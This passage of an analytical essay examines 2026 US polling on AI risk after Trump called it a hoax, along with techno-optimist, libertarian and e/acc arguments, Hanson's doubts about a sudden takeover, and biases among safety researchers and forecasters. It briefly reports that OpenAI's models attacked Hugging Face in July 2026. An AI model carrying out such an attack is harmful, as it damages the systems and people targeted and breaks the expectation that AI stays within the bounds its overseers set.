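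Several later polls have firm dates. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes interviews from the same week as the posts. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) followed within days. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) describes a poll from the first days of October. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll released on 7 October.

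The quickest survey, *Trump and AI* (2026), questioned 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Its results don't name the pollster, but it was probably the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and argues for safety rules. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), from June, has the same layout and sample size and almost the same weighting, which is good circumstantial evidence but not confirmation. If the institute did run the survey, its views are a reason to read the results with some caution, since it presented its June results under the title *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

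The table lists the polls by date, starting with a Fox News poll from May for comparison.

| Interviews | Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Fox News | Protecting the public comes before innovation | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| Before 14 September | UMass Poll | Oppose an AI data centre in their community | 52% | 76% | 65% |
| Almost all before 14 September | New York Times/Siena | Oppose building data centres for AI | 47% | 75% | 61% |
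| Uncertain (published 16 September) | Politico | There is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | – | – | 63% |
| 15–16 September | *Trump and AI* | Safety comes before innovation | 73% | 80% | 76% |
| 16–17 and 20 September | Rasmussen Reports | The government needs to regulate AI | – | – | 64% |
| 18–21 September | YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 29% | 53% | – |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% | 64% |
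| 1–5 October | Navigator Research | View AI favourably | 54% | – | 46% |
| Published 7 October | Reuters/Ipsos | The administration and Congress do not take AI's risks seriously enough | – | – | Most voters |

### Whether Republican opinion moved

These polls cannot show whether Republicans came to see AI as less dangerous after the posts, but they do rule out a sudden, widespread shift to Trump's view. In the two days after Trump called the danger a hoax, only 18% of Republicans put innovation before safety. Two weeks later, more than half still thought AI was developing too fast, and Labow reports that similar shares of both parties thought keeping AI under human control should be a very important government aim.

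The closest comparison of opinion before and after Trump's claim is between a Fox News poll in May and *Trump and AI* in September. The share who put safety or the public first was 4 points lower in September among Republicans, 3 points lower among Democrats, and 4 points lower among voters as a whole. The similar drop among Democrats, who were unlikely to be taking cues from Trump, suggests that his influence was not the cause. The shares probably fell because 11% of voters in the September survey answered "not sure", while almost everyone in the Fox poll picked a side. Among Republicans who chose between safety and innovation in September, 80% chose safety (73 out of 91). The wording also differed, so the comparison can't rule out a small change in either direction.

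Navigator Research did ask Republicans an identical question several times, though it asked how they felt about AI and not how dangerous they thought it was:

| Republicans' view of AI | Favourable | Unfavourable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 55% | 38% | +17 |
| September 2026 | 47% | 48% | −1 |
| 1–5 October 2026 | 54% | 39% | +15 |

The recovery between September and October fits the idea that Republicans followed Trump, but there are three reasons for doubt. Navigator's October report does not give the dates of the September interviews, which may also have taken place after the posts. The public also warmed to AI by 10 points over the same month, from −9 to +1, so part of the Republican change was probably not about party. Finally, Republican opinion in October had only returned to its December level. Bad news about AI over the summer, including the attack on Hugging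 Face, may have lowered it temporarily, and it may then have recovered without Trump's help.

Chance could also explain much of the 16-point change. If each poll included about 400 Republicans, which is typical of a national sample of 1,000, sampling error alone could move the difference between favourable and unfavourable answers by 13 or 14 points from one poll to the next.

The widest party gap on a question about risk comes from YouGov, which found that 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, 24 points fewer than Democrats. Eleven months earlier, Eom and colleagues had found a gap of less than 2 points, with 47% of Republicans calling AI very or extremely risky for society. The two Republican figures are not directly comparable, because Eom and colleagues combined the top two answers on their scale, while YouGov's figure counts only one. Eom and colleagues also described everyday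 uses of AI to respondents before asking about risk. If Republican concern did fall, it may have done so before Trump's posts, which came at the very end of those eleven months.

Rasmussen Reports asked the same question in March and in the week of the posts. Support for government regulation went from 61% to 64%, a change within the margin of error. These figures cover all voters, so a rise among Democrats could have offset a fall among Republicans.

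A modest effect would be very hard to see in polls of this kind. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 669 Republicans in late September, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Between two surveys of that size, a change of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. If half of Republicans heard about the posts and one in ten of those changed their answer, the Republican figure would shift by 5 points, which is enough to matter in politics but too little for these polls to detect.

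Many Republicans may not have received the cue. When *Trump and AI* asked whether Trump gave priority to innovation or safety, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. Some of the 28% may have taken his promise of a strong president as a promise of safety, and others may not have seen his posts. Although 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and most of the rest were unsure. If their answers had only reflected support for Trump, they would have approved of his AI policy too.

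Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to think the government should give high priority to competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In Goddard's account of the Politico poll, the public was split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Someone who thinks AI might destroy humanity may well still say its pace is about right if they think China would build it anyway. The 22-point party gap on whether AI is developing too fast therefore partly measures views of China.

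Data centres offer a separate test, because Trump had been praising them before September. In late August he wrote that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor" (Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*). Many Republicans did not adopt his view on this issue. UMass Poll found Republicans opposed to a local data centre by 52% to 18%, close to the 54% opposition Annenberg measured in the summer. Even his strongest MAGA supporters were opposed, by 42% to 25%.

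### Trump's tone in October and November

In a post on 19 September, Trump repeated the hoax claim but also promised an "AI Force" and a new official to oversee AI policy. On 4 October he announced the force as the "Super Intelligence Force", headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. He also signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" and told technology executives at a summit that their companies should "self-regulate", according to Navigator Research. Navigator found that 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit or the order.

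After that, Trump moved from denying the danger to admitting some of it, but his policy hardly changed. Reuters reported in early November that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, and added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

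Voters may have influenced Trump rather than the other way round. In the September polls, most Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. Congressional elections were due in early November, and members of his own party were telling reporters that his position was unpopular. This gave him good reason to soften his language, though he may also have learned something new about the technology.

The change gives pollsters a second chance to apply the cue test. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May. It told them that President Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI before release, and 77% supported the plan. The result can't show how many of them liked the testing and how many were loyal to Trump. If ARI had left his name out for half the sample,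 the difference in support between the halves could have been used to estimate his influence.

Trump went from considering government tests in May to calling the danger a hoax in September and accepting guardrails in November. Pollsters who asked voters the same question about AI's dangers throughout those months could check whether Republicans' concern fell and then rose as Trump's position changed, while Democrats' concern did not.

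## Techno-optimists and libertarians

Techno-optimists and libertarians both want governments to leave AI developers mostly alone. Techno-optimists expect AI to do so much good that delaying it would lead to avoidable deaths. Libertarians think officials will regulate it badly or use it to extend their own power. Only the techno-optimist argument depends on AI being powerful, so a libertarian can oppose regulation while expecting little of the technology. Many writers make both arguments.

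### Marc Andreessen's essays of 2023

Marc Andreessen co-founded the early web browser company Netscape and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that intelligent people do better at almost everything and that human intelligence built the modern world, so a machine that adds to human intelligence should improve almost everything too. Andreessen promised a tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist.

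He then dismissed four of five common fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful speech, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepted the fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things, but thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. He saw the greatest risk as China winning the AI race.

Andreessen called the fear of extinction from AI a category error. He argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He also asked what evidence would prove the fear wrong, and complained that he seldom got an answer. The question is fair, but it applies equally to his own claim that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", which no number of job losses in any one year could refute.

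Marc Andreessen argues that when machines make goods cheaper, people spend the money they save on other things, which creates new jobs supplying them. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he published in October 2023, adds the principle of comparative advantage. For example, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because an hour of legal work earns more than an hour of typing. Andreessen concludes that people will have jobs however good the machines become. But the principle implies only that people will have something useful to do, not that it will pay enough to live on. If an AI system can do the typing for a dollar an hour, no employer will pay a secretary much more than that. Andreessen also expects prices to fall almost to zero, which would help, but cheaper software doesn't lower the price of land.

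The manifesto also calls preventable deaths caused by slowing AI "a form of murder". This argument covers deaths from delayed cures but leaves out deaths that a dangerous system might cause if it were built sooner. Whether faster development saves lives overall depends on how many people such systems would kill, which is disputed.

In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) disputes Andreessen's description of techno-optimism as a material philosophy rather than a political one. The manifesto supports Meyer, since it praises free markets at length and lists socialism, central planning and the precautionary principle among its enemies.

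### Effective accelerationism

The manifesto's "patron saints" include Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a founder of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. Its early statement of principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, begins with the claim that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up energy. It argues that living things are good at this, that intelligence makes them better at it, and that markets direct resources to the organisations that do it best. The *Notes* conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

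The conclusion doesn't follow from the physics, because a law of nature describes what tends to happen, not what anyone should want. One reader of the *Notes* illustrated this with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the patient's body will return nutrients to the soil.

Andreessen expects people to remain in charge, but the movement's *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and expect minds to move into machines as they spread to the stars. Someone who believes this can agree with the most pessimistic safety researchers about how powerful AI will be and still welcome it. Their disagreement is partly about whether replacing humanity would be a loss, and evidence about AI's capabilities could not settle that question.

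### The claim that events had disproved the doomers

David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a more testable argument on 9 August 2025, two days after the release of GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his post with an endorsement by the economist Tyler Cowen. Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had predicted that the leading model would rapidly improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. He argued that five American companies instead had models of similar quality and kept overtaking one another. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) interpreted the post mainly as showing that fears of one dominant model now looked far-fetched.

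The leading models were close together in August 2025. This is good evidence against the idea that a small team would make one discovery and pull far ahead of everyone else, but weak evidence against a take-off that nobody expected to have started by then. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a take-off in 2027. She also thinks there was an 80% chance that the leading models would be close together in August 2025 if the take-off is coming, and a 90% chance if it is not. Seeing them close together lowers her estimate only from 20% to about 18%.

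Sacks added that the race was dynamic and "this could change". Several companies still compete at the frontier, as he said. But METR later estimated faster progress at Anthropic, probably due mostly to AI itself, which is a mild form of the self-improvement he thought events had ruled out.

### Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover

In 2008, long before there was an AI race to observe, the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect rivals to keep pace. He was debating the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a system able to redesign itself might go from weak to overwhelming very quickly. Hanson replied that economies grow through many small innovations in different places. Even the best company buys most of what it uses, and competitors soon copy its successes. He argued that one machine in one laboratory could overpower the world only by out-innovating everyone else combined.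 Hanson expected growth to speed up enormously at some point, but across the whole economy. He has also argued that fear of AI resembles a more general fear people have always had, that their descendants won't share their values.

Hanson's argument relies on knowledge being hard to gather in one place. Software weakens that assumption, because a company that trains one AI to be an excellent researcher can run many thousands of copies of it. The copies would still compete for chips and have to wait for experiments to finish, so how much they would help the leading company is an empirical question.

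### Thierer on panics, and what regulators can know

In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013), the libertarian policy analyst Adam Thierer offers an explanation of why people fear new technology and a framework for judging appeals to fear, with violent media as a case study. He defines a technopanic as an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new medium or technology. He argues that advocates make technopanics worse when they exaggerate a danger to win support for a policy, which he calls threat inflation. In *How Fear Affects Policy* (Knowledge Problem), the economist Lynne Kiesling adds that fear evolved to keep people alive but often does not match the real threats, and she suspects that it keeps outdated regulations in place. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic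 and Its Effects*, call 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for panics about AI.

The history of false alarms is a reasonable basis for a prior, provided one counts the true alarms too. Andreessen cites Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old panics about things such as electric light and radio. Because it collects mistaken predictions, it can't show how often pessimists are mistaken. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's June essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and where those people were in the archive. The physician Alice Hamilton, for example, correctly warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would poison the public, and companies went on selling it for decades.

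The libertarian case for restraint has a better foundation in the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on dispersed knowledge. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, who each know their own needs and circumstances. Prices combine this knowledge, but no planner can collect it. Knowledge of harms is dispersed too, because how a new tool will hurt people depends on how they use it, and nobody knows that until they have it. A regulator who writes the rules first must guess, while companies, customers and courts can correct mistakes as they appear. Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues for allowing experiments by default. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal essay that cites it, says that, more often than not, "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification".

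A Soviet factory manager needed 60 signatures for a flat iron, which supports Hayek's argument. But that argument is about ignorance, which can lead to errors in either direction. If officials can't foresee whether AI will be dangerous, neither can investors. People can also learn from mistakes only if they survive them and can reverse them, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Rules can be hard to reverse too. Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

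### Libertarians who fear AI in the hands of the state

Some libertarians are alarmed by AI because governments will have it. Sacks wrote in his August post that the most likely dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power" that used AI for censorship. He valued competition between companies partly because it made this harder. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* warns that fear of AI will concentrate authority in institutions that are slow to admit mistakes. Cato Institute's *The AI Future* rejects predictions of both doom and utopia and calls for "rights-respecting, iterative governance".

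People can believe in AI surveillance without believing in superintelligence, because it requires only software that can transcribe and search a country's telephone calls, which already exists. The Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic over mass domestic surveillance gave libertarians a concrete reason to worry.

However, very capable AI would pose a problem for the argument from dispersed knowledge. The e/acc *Notes* maintain that central control would fail even if the state could observe everything, because officials can use only models of society simple enough for people to understand. A superintelligent planner would not have that limitation. It might still fail, since people often discover what they want only by choosing, but anyone who calls AI a universal problem solver should explain why it could not solve the problem of central planning.

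### Strong AI for benefits, weak AI for dangers

A writer who describes AI as enormously capable when promising cures but as an ordinary program when discussing danger may be applying the double standard that the scrutiny test is meant to detect. The two quotations in each pair below are from the same person, made within a few months of each other and usually in the same essay. Sacks's remarks come from Bove (2026), *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, and Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

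| Author | On benefits | On danger |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | AI tutors will be "infinitely knowledgeable", and AI will help with tasks "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel" | AI "doesn't have goals" and is not going to come alive "any more than your toaster will" |
| Andreessen, October 2023 | "an intelligence takeoff that will expand our capabilities to unimagined heights" | People "will always be the masters of technology" |
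| Sacks, May and June 2026 | "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" | Of an imminent catastrophe, "there's very little evidence" |

A system can be extremely good at something without having any aims of its own or any means of acting on them. Software that predicts the shapes of proteins is very useful to people who design drugs, but it doesn't want anything and cannot order chemicals. If AI cures diseases in that way, a person can expect the cures and dismiss a takeover without contradiction, so Andreessen's essay need not be the bait and switch that Jacobs called it.

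The reply works well for programs that answer questions and less well for agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent needs a goal, which a person may supply, and access to tools and accounts. It can do harm in pursuing that goal without being alive, just as a chess program can capture a queen without feeling hostile. Andreessen promises assistants that accompany people throughout life and advisers to military commanders. He also calls AI "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world", a role that would give it many ways to act.

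That last remark comes from his warning about censorship. So Andreessen assumes AI is powerful when the danger is censorship or China, which he would meet with less regulation and faster development. When the danger might justify restricting companies, he likens AI to a toaster. The remedy also affected how participants judged the evidence in Kahan and colleagues' geoengineering experiment.

A double standard is harder to establish in Sacks's views on catastrophic risk, because he accepts that some capabilities are dangerous. In the June interview in which he saw little evidence of catastrophe, he also described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". His double standard is clearer on jobs. He credited AI with much of the increase of 172,000 jobs in May 2026 and cited that one month as evidence against an "imminent job apocalypse". Bove reports that the United States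 had added only 156,000 jobs in all of 2025, when AI was also spreading. Anyone who credits AI with the gains in May should at least consider whether it contributed to the weak job growth in 2025.

His claim about the economy also needs checking. Investment in computers, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of the first quarter's 2% growth, hence the claim that AI provided three-quarters of it. But that total includes software and research unrelated to AI, and it doesn't subtract imports, as economists do when they calculate growth. Even if the figure were right, the economy would still have grown by 0.5% without AI's share rather than halting.

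Other opponents of strict regulation assume the same level of AI capability when they assess benefits and dangers. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* grants that AI could help someone design a deadly virus and argues that the same AI could rapidly develop a vaccine. The argument may underrate how long it takes to vaccinate billions of people, but it assumes AI is equally capable in both cases. Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that superintelligence might come soon, but he still thought most proposals for governing it were premature. E/acc is also consistent about capability, since it expects very powerful AI and approves of it.

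### Predictions that came due

Andreessen put no dates on his promises, so they can't be checked against a deadline. Others with similar views gave dates. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose "Law of Accelerating Returns" the manifesto adopts, published a detailed timetable in 1999. Elon Musk, who has warned about AI but shares the optimists' confidence in fast progress, made a well-known promise about Tesla's cars.

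| Date | Who | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Life expectancy will exceed 100 by 2019 | Wrong: about 79 in the United States |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Computers will pass the Turing test by 2029 | Not yet due, but a model passed a short version in 2025 |
| 2012 | Hanson | At the recent rate of progress, human-level AI is two to four centuries away | Not yet due, but progress has been far faster |
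| 2019 | Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Wrong: there were none |
| 2020 | Hanson | OpenAI's GPT models will earn less than $1 billion by 2025 | Wrong |
| June 2025 | Sacks | AI will not bring 20% unemployment | Right so far |

Hanson based the 2012 estimate on asking AI researchers how far their own fields had come in 20 years. They typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability, which implies a total of 200 to 400 years at a constant pace. In 2020 he offered to bet on the GPT models' revenue. Sacks was responding to Amodei, who, according to KTVZ, had said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years (a period that runs to 2030) and raise unemployment to as much as 20%.

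Kurzweil and Musk predicted benefits too early, an error that fits their optimism. Kurzweil's predictions about what computers would be able to do were much more accurate than his predictions about what medicine would do with them, which fits the view that useful products arrive well after the capabilities they depend on. Hanson expected too little of AI, which fits his doubts about a sudden takeover. People who all oppose regulation have therefore made opposite errors about the technology. These are only six predictions, chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often either group is wrong.

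It is harder to judge whether someone was right to dismiss a hazard, because a warning usually covers a range of outcomes. Thierer's 2013 paper treated warnings about cyberattacks as threat inflation, when officials were speaking of a "digital Pearl Harbor". Thierer was right about the rhetoric, since no cyberattack has killed people on the scale of Pearl Harbor. But the hazard was real and growing. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, and in 2021 criminals shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast for days.

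Something similar has happened with AI. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that models were "at zero in terms of setting their own objective function" and needed heavy prompting and checking. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The attack was not a catastrophe, but it showed that Sacks's remark about objectives was much less reassuring than it had sounded. The remark may still be true, because a model can carry out such an attack while pursuing a goal that a person gave it.

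In June, Sacks said he was open to evidence of a problem. In September, as Trump was calling AI risk a hoax, Sacks said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off the latest calls for reform. Even if that were true, it would not affect whether Coxon's warnings were correct.

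### Investments and election money

Each side accuses the other of acting out of financial self-interest. Andreessen's June essay borrows an economist's distinction between "Baptists", who sincerely supported the prohibition of alcohol, and "bootleggers", who profited from it. He counts AI executives who ask for regulation among the bootleggers and says that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's fears.

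Both men had far more direct interests. TIME reports that Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. The New York Times counted 449 investments by Sacks in companies with ties to AI while he was advising the president, though he denied any conflict of interest.

The industry also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future, which favours light national rules over a patchwork of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Early in 2026, Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports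 candidates who want AI safeguards. These were early sums, with AI companies funding both sides of the debate over regulation.

Financial interest cannot explain all of these beliefs. Thierer published his account of technopanics in 2013, and Hanson argued against a sudden takeover in 2008, when hardly anyone could profit from either argument. Both also wrote too early to have taken cues from Trump.

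A financial interest does not show that a claim is false. Andreessen may praise AI because he owns shares in it, but he may also have invested because he already believed what he says about it. He himself writes that it "isn't sufficient" to impugn people's motives and that their arguments deserve an answer.

An investor's financial interest makes some of his beliefs about AI more reliable than others. If he overestimates what AI can do, he loses his own money on companies that fail, so he has good reason to judge capability accurately. If he underestimates the danger, other people may suffer most of the harm. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and presents this as proof of their generosity. But if innovators also bear only a small part of the harm, they have much less reason to be careful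 about risk than about capability.

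## AI safety researchers and forecasters

A researcher who overrates the dangers of AI may never be proved wrong. Estimates of those dangers differ enormously. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something similarly permanent) at 99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Both men know the technology well, so ignorance of how AI works cannot explain the gap.

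### The politics of people who work on AI

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 American adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Both groups could place themselves on a political scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). That spring, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed roughly 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Another survey that year reached 2,078 people involved in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety.

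| Group, 2024 | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| American public, same scale | 44% | 18% | 37% |
| Alignment researchers | about 55% "progressive" | – | 4 people |
| Effective altruists | 70% | 12% | 4.5% |

Another 7% of the effective altruists were libertarians. The AI researchers were mostly moderates. Only 13% of them chose the two points furthest to the left, compared with 20% of the public.

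None of these samples is fully reliable. Only 6% of the invited AI researchers took part, and about half of the participants came from Asia, where "left" may mean something different. Berg and colleagues found nearly all their respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for years. They also gave $40 to a safety organisation for each eligible response. About 40% of that money went to AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of funds, so some people may have answered mainly to support it.

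If the figures are roughly right, where people fall on the left–right scale cannot explain much of the dispute over catastrophe. AI researchers in general lean left about as much as effective altruists do, but many of the researchers are far less worried. The magazine writers who called AI autocomplete were also on the left.

Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about whether AI systems will ever have subjective experience, such as feeling pain, and tested whether politics predicted their views. Political orientation did not significantly predict when researchers expected this to happen. The only characteristic that did was how often they used generative AI, with frequent users expecting it sooner. But researchers further to the right were slightly less likely to think that such systems should have legal protection, and they gave more weight to the opinions of policymakers and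 the public. These analyses were exploratory, and with so many comparisons a few links could have appeared by chance. Forecasts about subjective experience are also a poor proxy for forecasts about extinction.

About two-thirds of alignment researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development. When Berg and his colleagues tried to predict each researcher's position from their personality and moral values, the best predictor was how highly the researcher valued liberty. Support for a pause or slowdown is a policy preference, though, rather than a belief about risk.

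### How selection can produce agreement

The best-known criticism of the AI safety community is that its members' views are biased by their careers rather than by party politics. People who already fear AI choose to work on AI safety. Their salaries often come from donors who share that fear, above all the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and their colleagues and friends are often in the same field. A researcher who decided the danger was small would undermine the case for her own job and perhaps lose her social circle. This could affect her judgment even if she is honest.

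Selection can distort a field's average opinion even if everyone in it reasons perfectly. If 900 of 1,000 computer scientists put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 1% and the other 100 put it at 20%, their average estimate is 2.9%. If half of the worried group and 2% of the others then go into AI safety, the new field has 50 worried members and 18 unworried ones, and its average estimate is 15%. That is about five times the average for the whole profession, although nobody has changed their mind. Agreement among safety researchers that AI is dangerous is therefore weak evidence of the danger.

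Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and distress, and suggest this may be part of what draws people to the subject. Thinking about extinction for work could also make researchers more anxious.

The same survey hints at social pressure. Most of the alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. Researchers who believe everyone else is more alarmed may keep quiet about their own doubts, which would make the group look even more alarmed. But the answers also suggest that many of them had not adopted the view they attributed to the group.

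*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the arguments may make people worry, which defenders of the community could cite as a sign that the arguments are good. Or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them, the same difficulty that arose over familiarity with nanotechnology. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to teach the arguments to a random half of a group of experts and see whether their estimates changed.

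The charge also applies to the other side. People who think AI might kill everyone are less likely to join a company that builds it, and employees who come to think this may leave. Agreement within AI companies that the risk is manageable is therefore weak evidence too. A professor who has spent thirty years improving AI would find it painful to conclude that the work endangers people. Sceptics have reputations to protect, and the companies have far more money at stake than the charities that fund safety research. Nobody knows how strong each of these pressures is, so they may not cancel out. They are a reason to give less weight to agreement within any of these groups, but they don't show which group is right.

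Some people have risked losing money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take them. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, and it answers the claim that people like him are merely "paid to be doomers", but it isn't evidence that he was right, since sincere people can reason badly.

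### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasts with dates can be checked whatever the forecasters' motives. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over a year or two, usually without special knowledge of the subject. The rest were experts on one of the threats.

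The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to see whether argument would bring the two groups closer to agreement. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

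Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters on AI risk. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. The institute later explored the disagreement in a structured debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk.

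Selection may account for some of this gap. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended an effective altruism meeting, so the experts were not a random sample of people who understand AI. Superforecasters could also be biased, because they earned their reputations on questions where the safest guess is usually that little will change.

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes results for four questions on AI progress. Three were about benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability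 each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On these questions, both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The specialists underestimated it even though they had a professional reason to think AI important and many of them were worried about it, which might have led them to exaggerate what it would soon do.

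How much these results should raise trust in the specialists depends on whether one counts the four outcomes together or separately. Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four, so they were not independent. Counted as a single surprise, using each group's average probability, they give odds of 2.5 to 1 in the specialists' favour. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should then raise their trust in the specialists from 50% to about 72%. Treating the outcomes as independent, by dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' for each one and multiplying the four ratios, would give odds of about 65 to 1.

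The experts did worse on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts were again more optimistic. Experts may simply expect faster change than superforecasters do, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

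Neither group's record is much evidence about the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how dangerous they thought AI or any other threat was. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters both held a wide range of views, whereas agreement among the most accurate would have been useful evidence.

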